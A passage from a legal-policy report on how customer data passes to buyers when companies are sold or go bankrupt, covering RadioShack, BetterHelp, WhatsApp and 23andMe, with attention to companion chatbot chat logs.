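A coalition of 38 states, led by Texas, took a harder line, arguing that the sale would break RadioShack's promises and so violate state laws against deceptive trade practices. Texas added that the Bankruptcy Code therefore barred the judge from approving the sale.

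#### The ombudsman's report

The US Trustee had appointed Elise Frejka, a New York lawyer, as ombudsman on 12 March. She had about two months to prepare, though the statute guarantees only seven days. *You Are Selling My What?* (Van Aalten, Victor and Whinery, 2015) gives the fullest account of her report. Frejka concluded that section 5 of the FTC Act "would likely prohibit" the transfer because it contradicted RadioShack's promises. She supported the sale anyway, on terms the states had negotiated with the company and the buyer in mediation two days earlier. Her reasons included the limited data involved, its relevance to the buyer's business, and the costs and benefits of asking every customer for consent.

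Frejka also told the court that the information was "not of a sensitive nature" and that most of it was publicly available. The Los Angeles Times column *The RadioShack bankruptcy shows you can’t trust a company’s privacy pledge* (2015) attacked this reasoning. It argued that RadioShack had made its promise without any exception for bankruptcy, and that the database "should have died with the company". It added that collecting 67 million addresses of electronics buyers from scratch would be expensive, even if each address was public.

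The column was right about the promise, but Frejka had a reasonable point about the harm, since a record of someone buying a phone charger is unlikely to embarrass them. Her argument depends on what the shop sells, though. Bradley describes how an ombudsman in the bankruptcy of Agent Provocateur, a lingerie chain, treated purchase records as more sensitive than usual because some customers had probably bought gifts for people other than their spouses.

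#### What the buyer received

The mediated terms removed a lot of information from the sale.

| Type of data | What RadioShack held | What General Wireless could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Customer files | About 117 million | No more than 67 million |
| Email addresses | About 8.5 million | Those active in the two years before bankruptcy |
| Details of each purchase | 117 fields | 7 fields, for purchases in the previous five years |
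| Telephone numbers | Yes | None |
| Credit and debit card numbers | Yes, in altered form | None |

The seven fields were the store number, the date and time, the product's stock number, its description, its price, the method of payment and the amount paid. RadioShack had originally wanted to sell 21 fields, and it had to destroy the personal data it did not transfer. General Wireless could not sell the data it bought or share it with anyone, including Sprint, the phone company that was about to share its shops, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Announces Settlement with RadioShack Over the Sale of Customer Data* (2015).

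The Texas Attorney General announced that "the overwhelming bulk" of the consumer data would be destroyed. That is a fair description of the purchase fields, but the settlement guaranteed the destruction of only about 50 million of the 117 million customer files, or 43%. The number transferred may have been much lower than the settlement allowed, because Frejka's report described a plan to sell only 11.9 million names and postal addresses, all from customers who had bought something in the previous year.

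Customers with an email address on file got the best notice. General Wireless had to email them before the transfer and give them seven days to opt out. If the email bounced, RadioShack could not transfer that person's data. Bradley found that most ombudsmen's reports did not require an opt-out before the transfer, so these terms were stricter than usual.

But CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data* reported that only about 8.3 million of the 67 million files on offer included an email address. The remaining customers, almost 59 million if RadioShack transferred every file, would get an individual notice only if General Wireless mailed them something within two years. They would then have 30 days to opt out by phone. General Wireless would already have their details by then, and opting out would stop further mailings but not require the company to delete the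 data. RadioShack also had to offer an opt-out on its website and by phone, which helped only people who knew about the sale.

Two of RadioShack's business partners fared better than its customers, who had a clear promise from the company but no contract lawyer to enforce it. Apple objected that its contract with RadioShack prohibited the sale of Apple customers' information, and AT&T claimed to own its customers' records. The final order required General Wireless to follow the Apple contract and excluded AT&T's customer information from the sale, according to InfoLawGroup's *RadioShack Bankruptcy Case Highlights Value of Consumer Data* (2015).

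Judge Brendan Shannon signed that order on 4 June. It repeated the statute's wording that "no showing was made" that the sale would violate other laws. The states had spent weeks preparing to make that showing but settled before the judge had to rule on it. As in Toysmart, no court decided whether a promise never to sell customer data is binding in bankruptcy.

### Ombudsmen in smaller sales

Smaller sales than RadioShack's can also involve an ombudsman. CareerBuilder + Monster, which ran two job-search sites, went bankrupt in June 2025 with an opening offer of $7 million for its job-board business. According to Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Reviewer Will Monitor CareerBuilder + Monster Asset Sale* (2025), the US Trustee chose Alan Chapell as ombudsman in July. *Monster.com Can Sell Assets For $69M In Ch. 11* (Lever, 2025) reported that the judge later approved the sale of all three of the company's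 businesses for a combined $68.6 million.

The job boards went to BOLD, which owns several career websites. On 30 July the company emailed its users that "job seeker data and other personal data" were being sold. The blog post *If you use Career Builder or Monster, you will want to read* (johnchiv, 2025) reproduces the text. The email referred users to the sites' privacy policies for any rights they might have, but did not offer a way to opt out of the transfer. Appointing an ombudsman therefore doesn't guarantee users even the choice that RadioShack gave to customers with email addresses.

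There have been small cases of this kind before, including one in Bradley's collection involving a wine-storage company with only 436 customers. Price is also a poor measure of how many people a sale affects. The offer for True.com's 43 million members was $700,000.

Courts do not always appoint an ombudsman. Van Aalten and colleagues cite two Delaware cases, Velocity Express in 2009 and the video-game publisher THQ in 2013, in which the court found an ombudsman unnecessary because the buyer had agreed to follow the seller's privacy policy. This reasoning is close to Commissioner Thompson's argument in Toysmart. In 2015 an Arizona judge refused the US Trustee's request for an ombudsman in the bankruptcy of the catalogue company SkyMall, whose policy did not prohibit the transfer.

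### The closest case to a chat log

Of the three companies' databases, XY Magazine's is the most like a collection of chat logs. It connected names and addresses to people's sexuality, many of those people were very young, and they had shared personal stories with a company that promised secrecy. Vladeck's argument about the passage of time also applies to chat logs. Someone who secretly used a companion app during a bad year of marriage may since have reconciled with her husband and started sharing an email account with him. If the app's new owner emailed to invite her back to her AI boyfriend, her husband could find out.

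XY had closed, its records were old, and its publisher wanted to destroy the data. But a chatbot company may still be running when it is sold, with users who may want to keep their conversations and managers who have a duty to get a good price for creditors. It probably also has a business-transfer clause, which makes its legal position more like True.com's. Abbott's demand for active consent would suit such a company better than immediate destruction, because users who wanted to stay could agree to the transfer and the company could delete everyone else's logs.

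RadioShack's main remedy was data minimisation, limiting data to what a particular purpose requires. It worked because the data came in separate fields, so the buyer could use a customer's address without her phone number or old receipts. A chat log is much harder to divide this way because the most sensitive material is in the text of the messages. A court could exclude old conversations or inactive accounts. But removing separate fields, such as the phone number and birth date of Dana, the invented user of Harbour, could still give the buyer her message about Chris.

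## WhatsApp, BetterHelp and the reach of Federal Trade Commission orders

When a solvent company sells itself or its database, no judge reviews the deal. The main federal check on what then happens to users' data is the FTC's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

### What the FTC can do to a solvent company

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices in general, without mentioning privacy policies. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The ban on deception fits a company that breaks a promise it is still making. A company that rewrites the promise first and then follows the new version is harder to accuse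 of deception, because its current policy is accurate, so the FTC relies on unfairness in those cases.

The FTC's sanctions for a first offence are weak. It generally can't fine a company for breaching section 5 alone, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the power it had used to win most refunds for consumers. Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. Most privacy cases therefore end in a consent order, a binding settlement that usually lasts 20 years. The company doesn't admit breaking the law, but it accepts detailed duties and can be fined for breaching them. In 2023, according to the FTC, the maximum fine was $50,120 per violation. If a court counted each user as a separate violation, a company that wrongly passed on 1,000 people's records could owe about $50 million.

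### Changing the promise after collecting the data

In 2004, the FTC brought its first case over a rewritten privacy policy. Gateway Learning, a California company that sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' details without their explicit consent. In April 2003, according to the FTC, it began renting them to marketers, along with the age ranges and gender of customers' children. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed this. It didn't tell existing customers, and it kept renting out data collected under the old policy until 1 July.

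Gateway relied on the new policy for only eleven days and had to give up the $4,608 it earned from the rentals. The FTC charged that Gateway's original promises were false, that it had deceived customers by not announcing the change as promised, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, then director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

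Gateway's old policy had offered customers a chance to opt out if the terms changed. The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), instead required Gateway to get opt-in consent before sharing the older data or applying any later material change to information it already held.

In 2023 the FTC extended the rule in a case against Vitagene, a DNA-testing company that had renamed itself 1Health.io. Until April 2020, Vitagene's policy let it share health and genetic data only for narrow purposes. The company then posted terms that allowed sharing with supermarket chains and supplement makers, among others, and applied them to existing customers without contacting them. In its complaint, *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, the FTC acknowledged that Vitagene had not yet shared anything under the new terms, but charged it with unfairness because it could start at any time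 without further notice.

Vitagene's old policy also contained a sentence in capital letters that treated later use of the service as agreement to changed terms. The FTC quoted this sentence and still called the change unfair, so it evidently doesn't accept continued use as consent. This matters for companion apps, whose users may open the app every day without reading an updated policy.

The same policy had a business-transfer clause, and the FTC did not object to it. The rule therefore seems to allow a sale that the policy permitted from the start. It restricts new owners who want to use old chat logs in ways the old policy excluded. Former users' logs should stay under the old promise indefinitely, because they will never see a request for consent.

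The FTC has repeated this rule for two decades, but its legal basis is weaker than that suggests. Gateway and Vitagene both settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC's claims against them were right. A consent order also binds only the company that accepts it and those legally connected to it. When Visa asked in 2004 for confirmation that Gateway's opt-in standard did not apply under the federal financial privacy law, the FTC replied that the order did not interpret or alter that law.

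### WhatsApp's promises under Facebook

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. Because Facebook bought the whole company, WhatsApp kept its data and its privacy obligations, which were stricter than Facebook's. WhatsApp had promised not to use phone numbers for marketing without consent and not to keep messages after delivering them, according to Next TV's *FTC Advises Facebook On WhatsApp Privacy Expectations*.

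In April 2014, before Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp closed, Jessica Rich of the FTC, who wrote to the RadioShack ombudsman a year later, told both companies by letter that WhatsApp had to keep its promises whoever owned it. If it broke them, both companies could be violating section 5 of the FTC Act, and Facebook might also be violating a consent order from an earlier privacy case. According to the FTC's summary of the letter, the companies would need affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data they had already collected. For data collected later, Rich only recommended an opt-out.

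On 25 August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' account data, including their verified phone numbers, with Facebook, partly for targeted advertising. According to the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, WhatsApp had more than a billion users, who were given 30 days to opt out. Opting out stopped Facebook from using the data for advertising and product suggestions, but Facebook would still receive it for purposes such as fighting spam.

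For the data WhatsApp already held, this fell short of what Rich had asked for, because she had required people's agreement and WhatsApp took their silence as agreement. The Center and EPIC (2016) complained to the FTC that the change was unfair and deceptive. Jared Ho, an official in the FTC's privacy division, replied in September that the agency would "carefully review" the allegations, according to MLex's *FTC will 'carefully review' WhatsApp/Facebook privacy complaint* (2016). EPIC reported that he also said the FTC would enforce its order against Facebook.

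The FTC never announced a case over the 2016 change. Its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 resolved a complaint about other conduct, but the privacy programme it required Facebook to adopt also covered WhatsApp.

#### What European regulators did

European authorities moved faster and relied on different law. In September 2016, Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered Facebook to stop collecting German WhatsApp users' data and to delete any it had received. In April 2017, a Hamburg court refused to suspend the ban on using the data without consent. By then, Facebook had paused its use of European users' WhatsApp data for advertising.

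In Britain, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham concluded in March 2018 that WhatsApp had no lawful basis for its plan to share user data with Facebook. The company signed an undertaking not to share UK users' data for Facebook's own purposes until the sharing could comply with the EU's new data protection regulation. Denham could not fine WhatsApp, because it assured her that no such sharing had taken place.

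In May 2017, Italy's competition authority fined WhatsApp €3 million for leading users to believe that they had to accept the data sharing to keep using the service. The same month, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the 2014 merger review, but did not undo the merger. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically, but the Commission found that Facebook's staff had known this was possible.

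#### What the letter achieved

Rich's letter set out the FTC's position before the deal closed, so neither company could later claim not to have known it. It also gave privacy groups a written standard for judging the 2016 change. It may have helped persuade WhatsApp to offer existing users an opt-out, though that is a guess. But the letter was a staff warning with no legal force of its own, and the FTC did not follow it with a lawsuit. The agency sent another warning letter in 2025, when 23andMe was for sale.

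In April 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which is meant to let only the sender and recipient read a message. Facebook therefore received phone numbers and account data but no store of readable conversations. The State of Texas (2026) disputes this in a lawsuit, alleging that WhatsApp's claims about private messages are false. The petition also cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that a US investigation into similar allegations had ended.

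Most companion chatbots can't offer the same protection, because the company's system has to read a message to answer it and usually keeps the text to continue the conversation later. Who owns the company then affects who can see the log. In a letter to Meta (formerly Facebook), US senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley cited a whistleblower's unproven allegation that 41,225 employees across Meta and its platforms had access to WhatsApp users' phone numbers in February 2025. Similar access to a companion app's conversations would be far more harmful.

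### The clauses of the BetterHelp order

The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had promised to keep health information private and then sent data to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. The data included whether a person had been in therapy before and scrambled email addresses, which these companies could match to their own users. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million and accepted a 20-year order in July 2023. In the notice it had to email to users, BetterHelp stated that it had not shared their therapy conversations.

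The order still covers those conversations, because the definitions in the FTC's *In the Matter of BetterHelp, Inc* go well beyond the data in the original dispute. They include any identifiable information about a person's past, present or future mental health, and anything the company infers from it. The Bankruptcy Code's definition may not cover the message in which Dana, the invented user of Harbour, wrote about medication and dying, but an order like BetterHelp's would cover it as health information, along with a note in which Harbour's software labelled her a suicide risk.

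#### Who is bound

The order defines BetterHelp to include its "successors and assigns". An assign is someone to whom a company transfers property or rights. The order also binds BetterHelp's officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them who has actual notice of the order.

BetterHelp must get affirmative express consent before it discloses a user's information to any third party. The company has to disclose the purpose and the recipients prominently and separately from its general privacy policy, and it must provide an easy way to withdraw consent. Consent doesn't count if the company obtained it through a screen designed to undermine the user's choice.

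The consent requirement applies less clearly to a sale of the data. The order's definition of a third party excludes BetterHelp, and its definition of BetterHelp includes successors. A buyer of the whole business could therefore argue that it is not a third party and that BetterHelp may give it the records without users' consent. Commissioner Thompson made a similar argument in Toysmart. A company that bought only the database would have more trouble calling itself a successor, though it might claim to be an assign. The better reading is probably that an unrelated data buyer needs users' consent, since otherwise BetterHelp could avoid the requirement by calling any disclosure a sale.

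Two months later, the FTC dealt with this problem directly in its order against Vitagene, *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*. Under the order, Vitagene can transfer health information without customers' consent only if it sells the information together with other assets to a single buyer. The buyer must agree by contract to follow the privacy policy that applied when Vitagene collected the data, and to get affirmative consent before making material changes. These are essentially the Toysmart terms, written down before any sale, except that the buyer doesn't have to be in a similar business. Customers still have no say in the transfer itself.

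#### What must be deleted

BetterHelp had to identify every third party that had received information without consent, tell it to delete the data, and demand written confirmation. Those recipients were not parties to the order, so the FTC relied on BetterHelp's request and on commercial pressure. BetterHelp could not advertise through them or send them more data until it had confirmed that they had received the instructions, but it didn't have to wait for them to delete the data.

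The order required BetterHelp to publish a retention schedule with a fixed deletion deadline for each type of information, and to keep data only as long as necessary for the original purpose. Unlike some other FTC orders, it did not require the company to destroy its own records or any AI models built from them. The retention requirement may be the most useful clause if a company is later sold, since a buyer can't acquire records that no longer exist. It would be harder to apply to a companion app, which could argue that remembering old conversations is the purpose of the service.

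#### What must be reported

| | Gateway Learning (2004) | BetterHelp (2023) | Vitagene (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names successors and assigns? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets conditions for a buyer of the data? | No | No | Yes |
| When must the FTC hear of a sale of the company? | Normally 30 days before | Within 14 days of the change | Within 14 days of the change |
| Does the reporting clause expressly cover a sale of assets that include health data? | No | No | Yes |
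| When must the FTC hear of a bankruptcy? | Normally 30 days before the filing | Within 14 days of the filing | Within 14 days of the filing |

The reporting clauses became weaker between 2004 and 2023. Gateway had to warn the FTC before a sale, which gave the agency time to object. BetterHelp can report a sale up to two weeks after it closes, by which time the buyer may already have copied the database. BetterHelp's duty applies to changes in the "structure" of the business, such as a merger or the sale of a company, so a sale of the database alone might not qualify. Vitagene has to report any change in the ownership of assets that include health information.

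For ten years, BetterHelp must also give a copy of the order to any business that results from such a change and obtain a signed acknowledgement. The signature is useful evidence if the new owner later says it didn't know about the order.

### When an order binds the buyer

After a share sale, the order still binds the company, because it is the same legal person. If the company sells its assets instead, the question is whether the order can also bind the buyer, which is a separate legal person.

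The leading case is *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973). Golden State Bottling, a soft-drinks business in California, had unlawfully dismissed a driver, Kenneth Baker, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered it to reinstate him with back pay. The company then sold the business to All American Beverages, which knew about the order and continued the business without substantial changes. The Supreme Court held that the Board could require All American to reinstate Baker and make it jointly liable with the seller for his back pay.

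The Court reasoned that a buyer who knows about an order can pay a lower price or make the seller promise to cover the cost, whereas the employee has no control over the sale. All American had also received a hearing before the Board held it liable. The reasoning fits chat logs fairly well, because a user such as Dana has no say in who buys Harbour, while the buyer can read any FTC order against the company and adjust its offer.

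Suppose Harbour had accepted an order like BetterHelp's, and a rival then bought its app, brand and database and kept most of its staff. If the rival knew about the order, the FTC would have a strong case that it had to comply. If an AI developer bought only the conversations, the case would be much weaker, because the developer would not be continuing Harbour's business. The FTC would do better to pursue Harbour for disclosing the logs without consent. It could also argue that a developer who knew about the order had acted in concert with Harbour to break it.

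The Supreme Court explained in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that putting the words "successors and assigns" in an order doesn't automatically bind every later owner. A court has to examine the relationship between buyer and seller. A buyer with no knowledge of the order falls outside the rule in *Golden State*, which is why the signed acknowledgement in BetterHelp's order matters. The buyer must also have a chance to contest its liability before the FTC can collect penalties from it.

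*Golden State* is also limited because it rested partly on the aims of federal labour law, especially avoiding unrest at work and protecting employees. Courts have since extended similar reasoning to employment discrimination, but apparently none has applied it to the buyer of a database under an FTC privacy order. A bankruptcy judge's power to sell property free and clear may narrow the rule further.

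The FTC can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring the seller to put the duties in the sale contract, as it did with Vitagene. By signing, the buyer itself agrees to the old policy. If the seller doesn't get the buyer to sign, the seller breaches the order, but that may not help users much if it has already spent the money and closed.

### The companion chatbot inquiry

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, sending demands for information to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies (Fortune, 2025). It said it was concerned about the effect on children and teenagers, and asked what the companies had done to test their chatbots' safety and to inform users and parents of the risks. The FTC also asked how the companies made money from conversations and what they did with users' inputs, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt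 Kurnit, *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC require companies to answer questions for a study, and the agency used it to question Character Technologies about its chats. Lawyers call these demands "orders" too, but they don't restrict what the recipient does with its data, so the company remained as free to sell the chats as before.

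By early December 2026, the FTC had apparently published no findings from the inquiry and no consent order on a companion chatbot's handling of its logs. Its other work on AI addressed different issues. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which AI developers would probably be deceiving consumers if they steered a model's answers towards goals that users did not expect. The proposal concerned the accuracy of answers, so it would not have protected users' messages. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) attacked it as a violation of free speech. In October the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

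### Companies under no order

A chatbot company that is not under an FTC order is bound only by general law, including section 5, state consumer-protection and privacy statutes, the federal rules on children's data, and any enforceable contract with its users. The special duties in BetterHelp's order don't apply to it, so it doesn't have to tell the FTC that it has sold its logs, give the buyer a copy of any order, or submit to an outside privacy assessment every two years.

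The FTC could still sue such a company, or its buyer, for breaking an old promise. But it would first have to discover the sale and then prove that the conduct was deceptive or unfair, without the threat of fines for breaching an existing order. Enforcement also depends heavily on the agency's priorities, because new commissioners can't cancel a company's promise to its users but can decide not to enforce it. In September 2026 the agency withdrew a Biden-era policy that required health apps to warn users when their medical data had been breached, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

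## The sale of 23andMe

23andMe sold home DNA tests. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and received an analysis of their ancestry and inherited risk of certain diseases. On 23 March 2025, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in St. Louis, Missouri, and proposed to sell its business, including genetic data from about 15 million people. The case led to a 211-page ombudsman's report and to what was apparently the first court ruling on whether a bankrupt company can ignore state privacy laws when it sells customer data.

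Like a chat log, a DNA record can't be changed after a leak, and it reveals things about other people, in this case relatives who never took a test. 23andMe also held health surveys, uploaded medical records, and family trees in which customers had entered details about their relatives, according to state attorneys general in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025). In 2023 hackers obtained some of the company's personal data on almost 7 million customers, and the resulting lawsuits helped push it into bankruptcy.

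### The argument over an ombudsman

The day after filing, 23andMe asked the bankruptcy judge, Brian Walsh, to approve rules for an auction and to decide that the sale did not require a consumer privacy ombudsman. It argued that the Bankruptcy Code's limit on sales of customer data did not apply because its privacy policy said that personal information might be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy. White and Williams thought this argument had a legal basis. Walsh approved the auction rules but did not rule out an ombudsman.

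A week later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2025) sent a letter to the US Trustee's office. He noted that 23andMe also held messages that genetic relatives had sent each other through its service. He wrote that the company had to keep its privacy promises and that any buyer should expressly agree to follow them. He relied on the business-transfer clause, which promised that the privacy policy would still apply to the data after a sale. Unlike Jessica Rich's letter about RadioShack ten years earlier, Ferguson's did not suggest asking customers for consent.

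On 7 April, 23andMe still denied that the law required an ombudsman, but offered as a compromise to hire a "customer data representative". According to Mondaq's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*, this person would have reported on whether a sale complied with the company's policies and privacy laws, and weighed consumers' interests against "maximizing value to creditors". Much of this overlaps with an ombudsman's work. The main difference was that 23andMe would have chosen the representative itself.

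More than 25 states objected that 23andMe wanted someone who would "tell this court everything is fine", Knauth reported in *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy*. Texas formally asked for an ombudsman, and the company gave in to the request the day before the hearing. On 29 April, Walsh approved an agreement that gave the ombudsman an initial budget of $300,000. The US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis.

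The agreement required Richards to answer seven questions. Five were whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies, whether it would violate other laws, how it would affect customers' privacy, what other costs or benefits it would have for them, and which changes would reduce the harm. The other two concerned the cybersecurity of 23andMe and of any buyer. The statute does not mention cybersecurity, but it was an obvious subject after the 2023 breach.

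### Regeneron and TTAM

Seven bidders took part in the auction, which began on 14 May with an opening bid of $52 million. Regeneron, a pharmaceutical company, won with $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit, came second with $146 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up TTAM after the bankruptcy filing, and she and her affiliates provided all its money.

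TTAM then offered $305 million, and Walsh allowed a final round of bidding. Regeneron did not raise its bid, so TTAM won on 13 June. The price was about $23 for each of the roughly 13 million remaining customers, compared with 20 cents in the Toysmart case and less than 2 cents in True.com's. TTAM was buying a working business as well as a database, but 23andMe's creditors still had far more to lose from a failed sale than Toysmart's did.

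Some critics distrusted the buyer. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen asked California to investigate TTAM in *Public Citizen Urges California AG to Investigate Former 23andMe CEO's Acquisition*, which put the word "non-profit" in quotation marks. The state attorneys general worried that the same data might have less legal protection under TTAM than under 23andMe, because many state privacy laws exempt non-profits.

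### What Richards reported

Richards filed his report on 11 June, while both bidders were still competing. According to WashU, his university, he and his colleague Ryan Durrie had spent more than a month on it, meeting the company, both bidders, the creditors' committee, regulators and lawyers for victims of the breach. The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* reported that customers also wrote to him about their fears, and that he drew on their messages for his recommendation.

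#### The old and new privacy statements

Whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's promises depended on which promises counted. The company had updated its main privacy statement 22 times since 2007. Walsh's later ruling on the sale, the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, summarises the versions that Richards compared. In every one, 23andMe warned customers that a merger, acquisition or sale of assets might include their information, and said that the privacy statement would bind the buyer. It added the word "bankruptcy" to this clause in June 2022.

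Other passages suggested the opposite. A summary in earlier versions said the company would not "sell, lease, or rent" a person's individual information without explicit consent. A separate notice for Californians said in bold type that "we do not sell your Personal Information", until the company removed the sentence in December 2022. Elsewhere on its website, 23andMe repeatedly told customers that they controlled their genetic data.

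Richards thought that the company's "policy" included all these statements, and that the version binding a customer might depend on when she signed up. Many customers rarely logged in, so they might never have seen the later versions. According to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy*, he considered it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer understood that her data could be sold in bankruptcy, because the company's general assurances about privacy were far more prominent.

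He therefore could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with the company's policies, a weaker claim than saying that 23andMe had broken a promise. One clause permitted the transfer, but the company's assurances seemed to rule it out. The Texas attorney general had found a similar conflict at True.com.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb called the report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It argued that customers would not see much difference between a sale in bankruptcy and an ordinary merger, and that a promise not to share DNA with insurers or employers doesn't rule out a sale to a new owner who keeps the same promise. Both points are reasonable, but the firm's argument is weaker against the notice to Californians, in which the company said without exception that it did not sell their information.

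The attorneys general, by contrast, overstated how much the older terms restricted a sale. Citing the FTC's Gateway Learning case, they argued that everyone who had joined before June 2022 was entitled to those terms, which they summarised as "no sale without the customer's explicit consent". But the sentence they quoted restricted only sales to third parties "for research purposes", and the older terms already had a clause covering a sale of assets.

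#### His recommendations

Richards also could not rule out that the sale would violate other laws, especially state laws on genetic data. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reported that he recommended that 23andMe obtain "separate, affirmative consent" from customers before the transfer. He thought the court should require this even if the law did not.

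In case Walsh would not go that far, Richards also suggested letting the buyer take the data but barring it from using any customer's records until that customer agreed. His least protective option was to send every customer a direct notice explaining how to delete their data.

Some of his other proposals would suit chat logs too. He wanted the buyer to promise not to use the data against customers' best interests. He also wanted the buyer to let relatives delete a dead customer's data, and to close accounts whose owners had not logged in for years and did not answer emails.

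### The consent laws and the two-step sale

Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued on 9 June to block 23andMe from selling customers' data without their consent, according to Global News. They asked the court to decide whether the company had enough rights to the data to sell it. They argued that bankruptcy gives a company no more rights over its property than it had before.

States had stronger laws to rely on than in the RadioShack case, where they had mostly used general laws against deception. Several had passed statutes specifically for companies that sell DNA tests to consumers. The Texas statute requires "separate express consent" before such a company transfers or discloses a person's genetic data to anyone except its vendors and service providers. Ticking a box when joining does not count, because the customer must respond to a notice about the particular transfer.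 Under a broader Florida law, selling someone's DNA results without express consent can be a felony.

According to a U.S. Senate hearing record, the model statute that several states adopted generally applies only to direct-to-consumer genetic testing companies. It would probably not protect a user who told a chatbot that she carried a gene for breast cancer.

#### Avoiding the word "transfer"

23andMe first tried to address the consent laws by describing the deal in its draft contracts as only a change of ownership, not a "sale, transfer or disclosure" of customer data. The states compared this to painting a horse and calling it a zebra. They pointed out that an investor could have made a real change of ownership, without moving any data, by buying 23andMe's shares. But then the company would have kept its liability for the 2023 breach, which the bidders did not want.

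TTAM's contract offered another structure, called the Equity Toggle. 23andMe chose it on 14 June, three days after Richards filed his report. It had two steps:

1. 23andMe would create a subsidiary, known as Newco, and sell it the business and the data free and clear of old claims, in return for a promissory note.
2. 23andMe would then sell Newco's shares to TTAM.

The company argued that the first step kept the data within the same corporate family and that the second was only a share sale. Newco would start without the old debts, as in an asset sale, but TTAM's purchase of its shares would not move any customer data.

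The contract also included a fallback, the Plan Toggle, which allowed 23andMe to reorganise under a Chapter 11 plan and issue new shares to TTAM. The data would stay with the company, so the consent laws would not apply. Preparing the plan would take several months.

### Why the judge approved the sale

More than 30 states objected at first, but by the end of the two-day hearing in June, many had settled or stopped actively opposing the sale. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed it. Walsh ruled against them on 27 June, although he agreed with them on an important point.

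#### State privacy laws still apply

23andMe and TTAM had argued that the Bankruptcy Code overrides state restrictions on selling customer data if the company's privacy policy allows the sale. They relied on section 363(b)(1), which covers sales that fit the policy in paragraph (A) and sales that breach it in paragraph (B). Only paragraph (B) mentions other laws.

Walsh rejected this argument. He read both paragraphs as extra conditions on a company's power to sell, so meeting one did not remove any other legal requirement. 23andMe's theory would have had odd results. A company with no privacy policy would have to obey state law, but one whose policy banned some transfers and allowed others could ignore it. Walsh also imagined a state law that prohibited a streaming service from disclosing what its subscribers watched. Under the same theory, the service could file for bankruptcy and sell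 the viewing histories anyway.

This part of the ruling is the most useful for chatbot users. On Walsh's reasoning, if a state required consent before a company transferred chat logs, a bankrupt company could not use a business-transfer clause to avoid that law. He left open whether a particular state law might conflict with bankruptcy law in some other way, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow him.

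#### Which policy counts

Walsh disagreed with Richards about 23andMe's privacy policy. He held that section 363(b)(1) refers only to the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. Because a judge has to decide quickly whether to appoint an ombudsman, Walsh thought Congress could not have wanted the court to study every old webpage first. He added that inserting the word "bankruptcy" in 2022 had made no real difference, because earlier versions already covered a sale of assets.

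Walsh acknowledged that this lets a company weaken its policy just before going bankrupt. But he thought customers would probably lose only the ombudsman, since the company would still have to obey other laws. He also said he might well have appointed an ombudsman in this case anyway. His reasoning is somewhat reassuring for customers in states with strong privacy laws, but less so for those who depend mainly on the company's promise.

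The states did not argue at the hearing that the sale would be a deceptive trade practice. So, as with Toysmart and RadioShack, the court never decided whether selling the data would have made the company's earlier promises deceptive.

#### Whether Newco needed consent

Walsh agreed with the states that the first step of the deal was a transfer. The remaining question was whether a wholly owned subsidiary was a separate "person" or, in California's law, a "third party". He argued that the statutes, read literally, would require a testing company to ask all its customers for consent whenever it hired an employee who handled DNA data, so they must contain some unwritten exceptions. He decided that one of these covered transfers to a subsidiary that kept the business running and did not harm customers.

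He did not extend the exception to every subsidiary. Moving the data to a subsidiary that marketed drugs, for example, could still require consent. As for the second step, the statutes did not regulate who owned a testing company's shares.

The weak point is how the two steps fit together. Walsh's examples involved companies that reorganised themselves and kept the data, whereas 23andMe created Newco to sell it. Walsh considered treating the steps as one transaction but found that this did not help, because TTAM could have reached the same result by several routes, only some of which raised a problem under the consent laws. He wrote that each side accused the other of preferring form to substance, and that neither argument was "preposterous".

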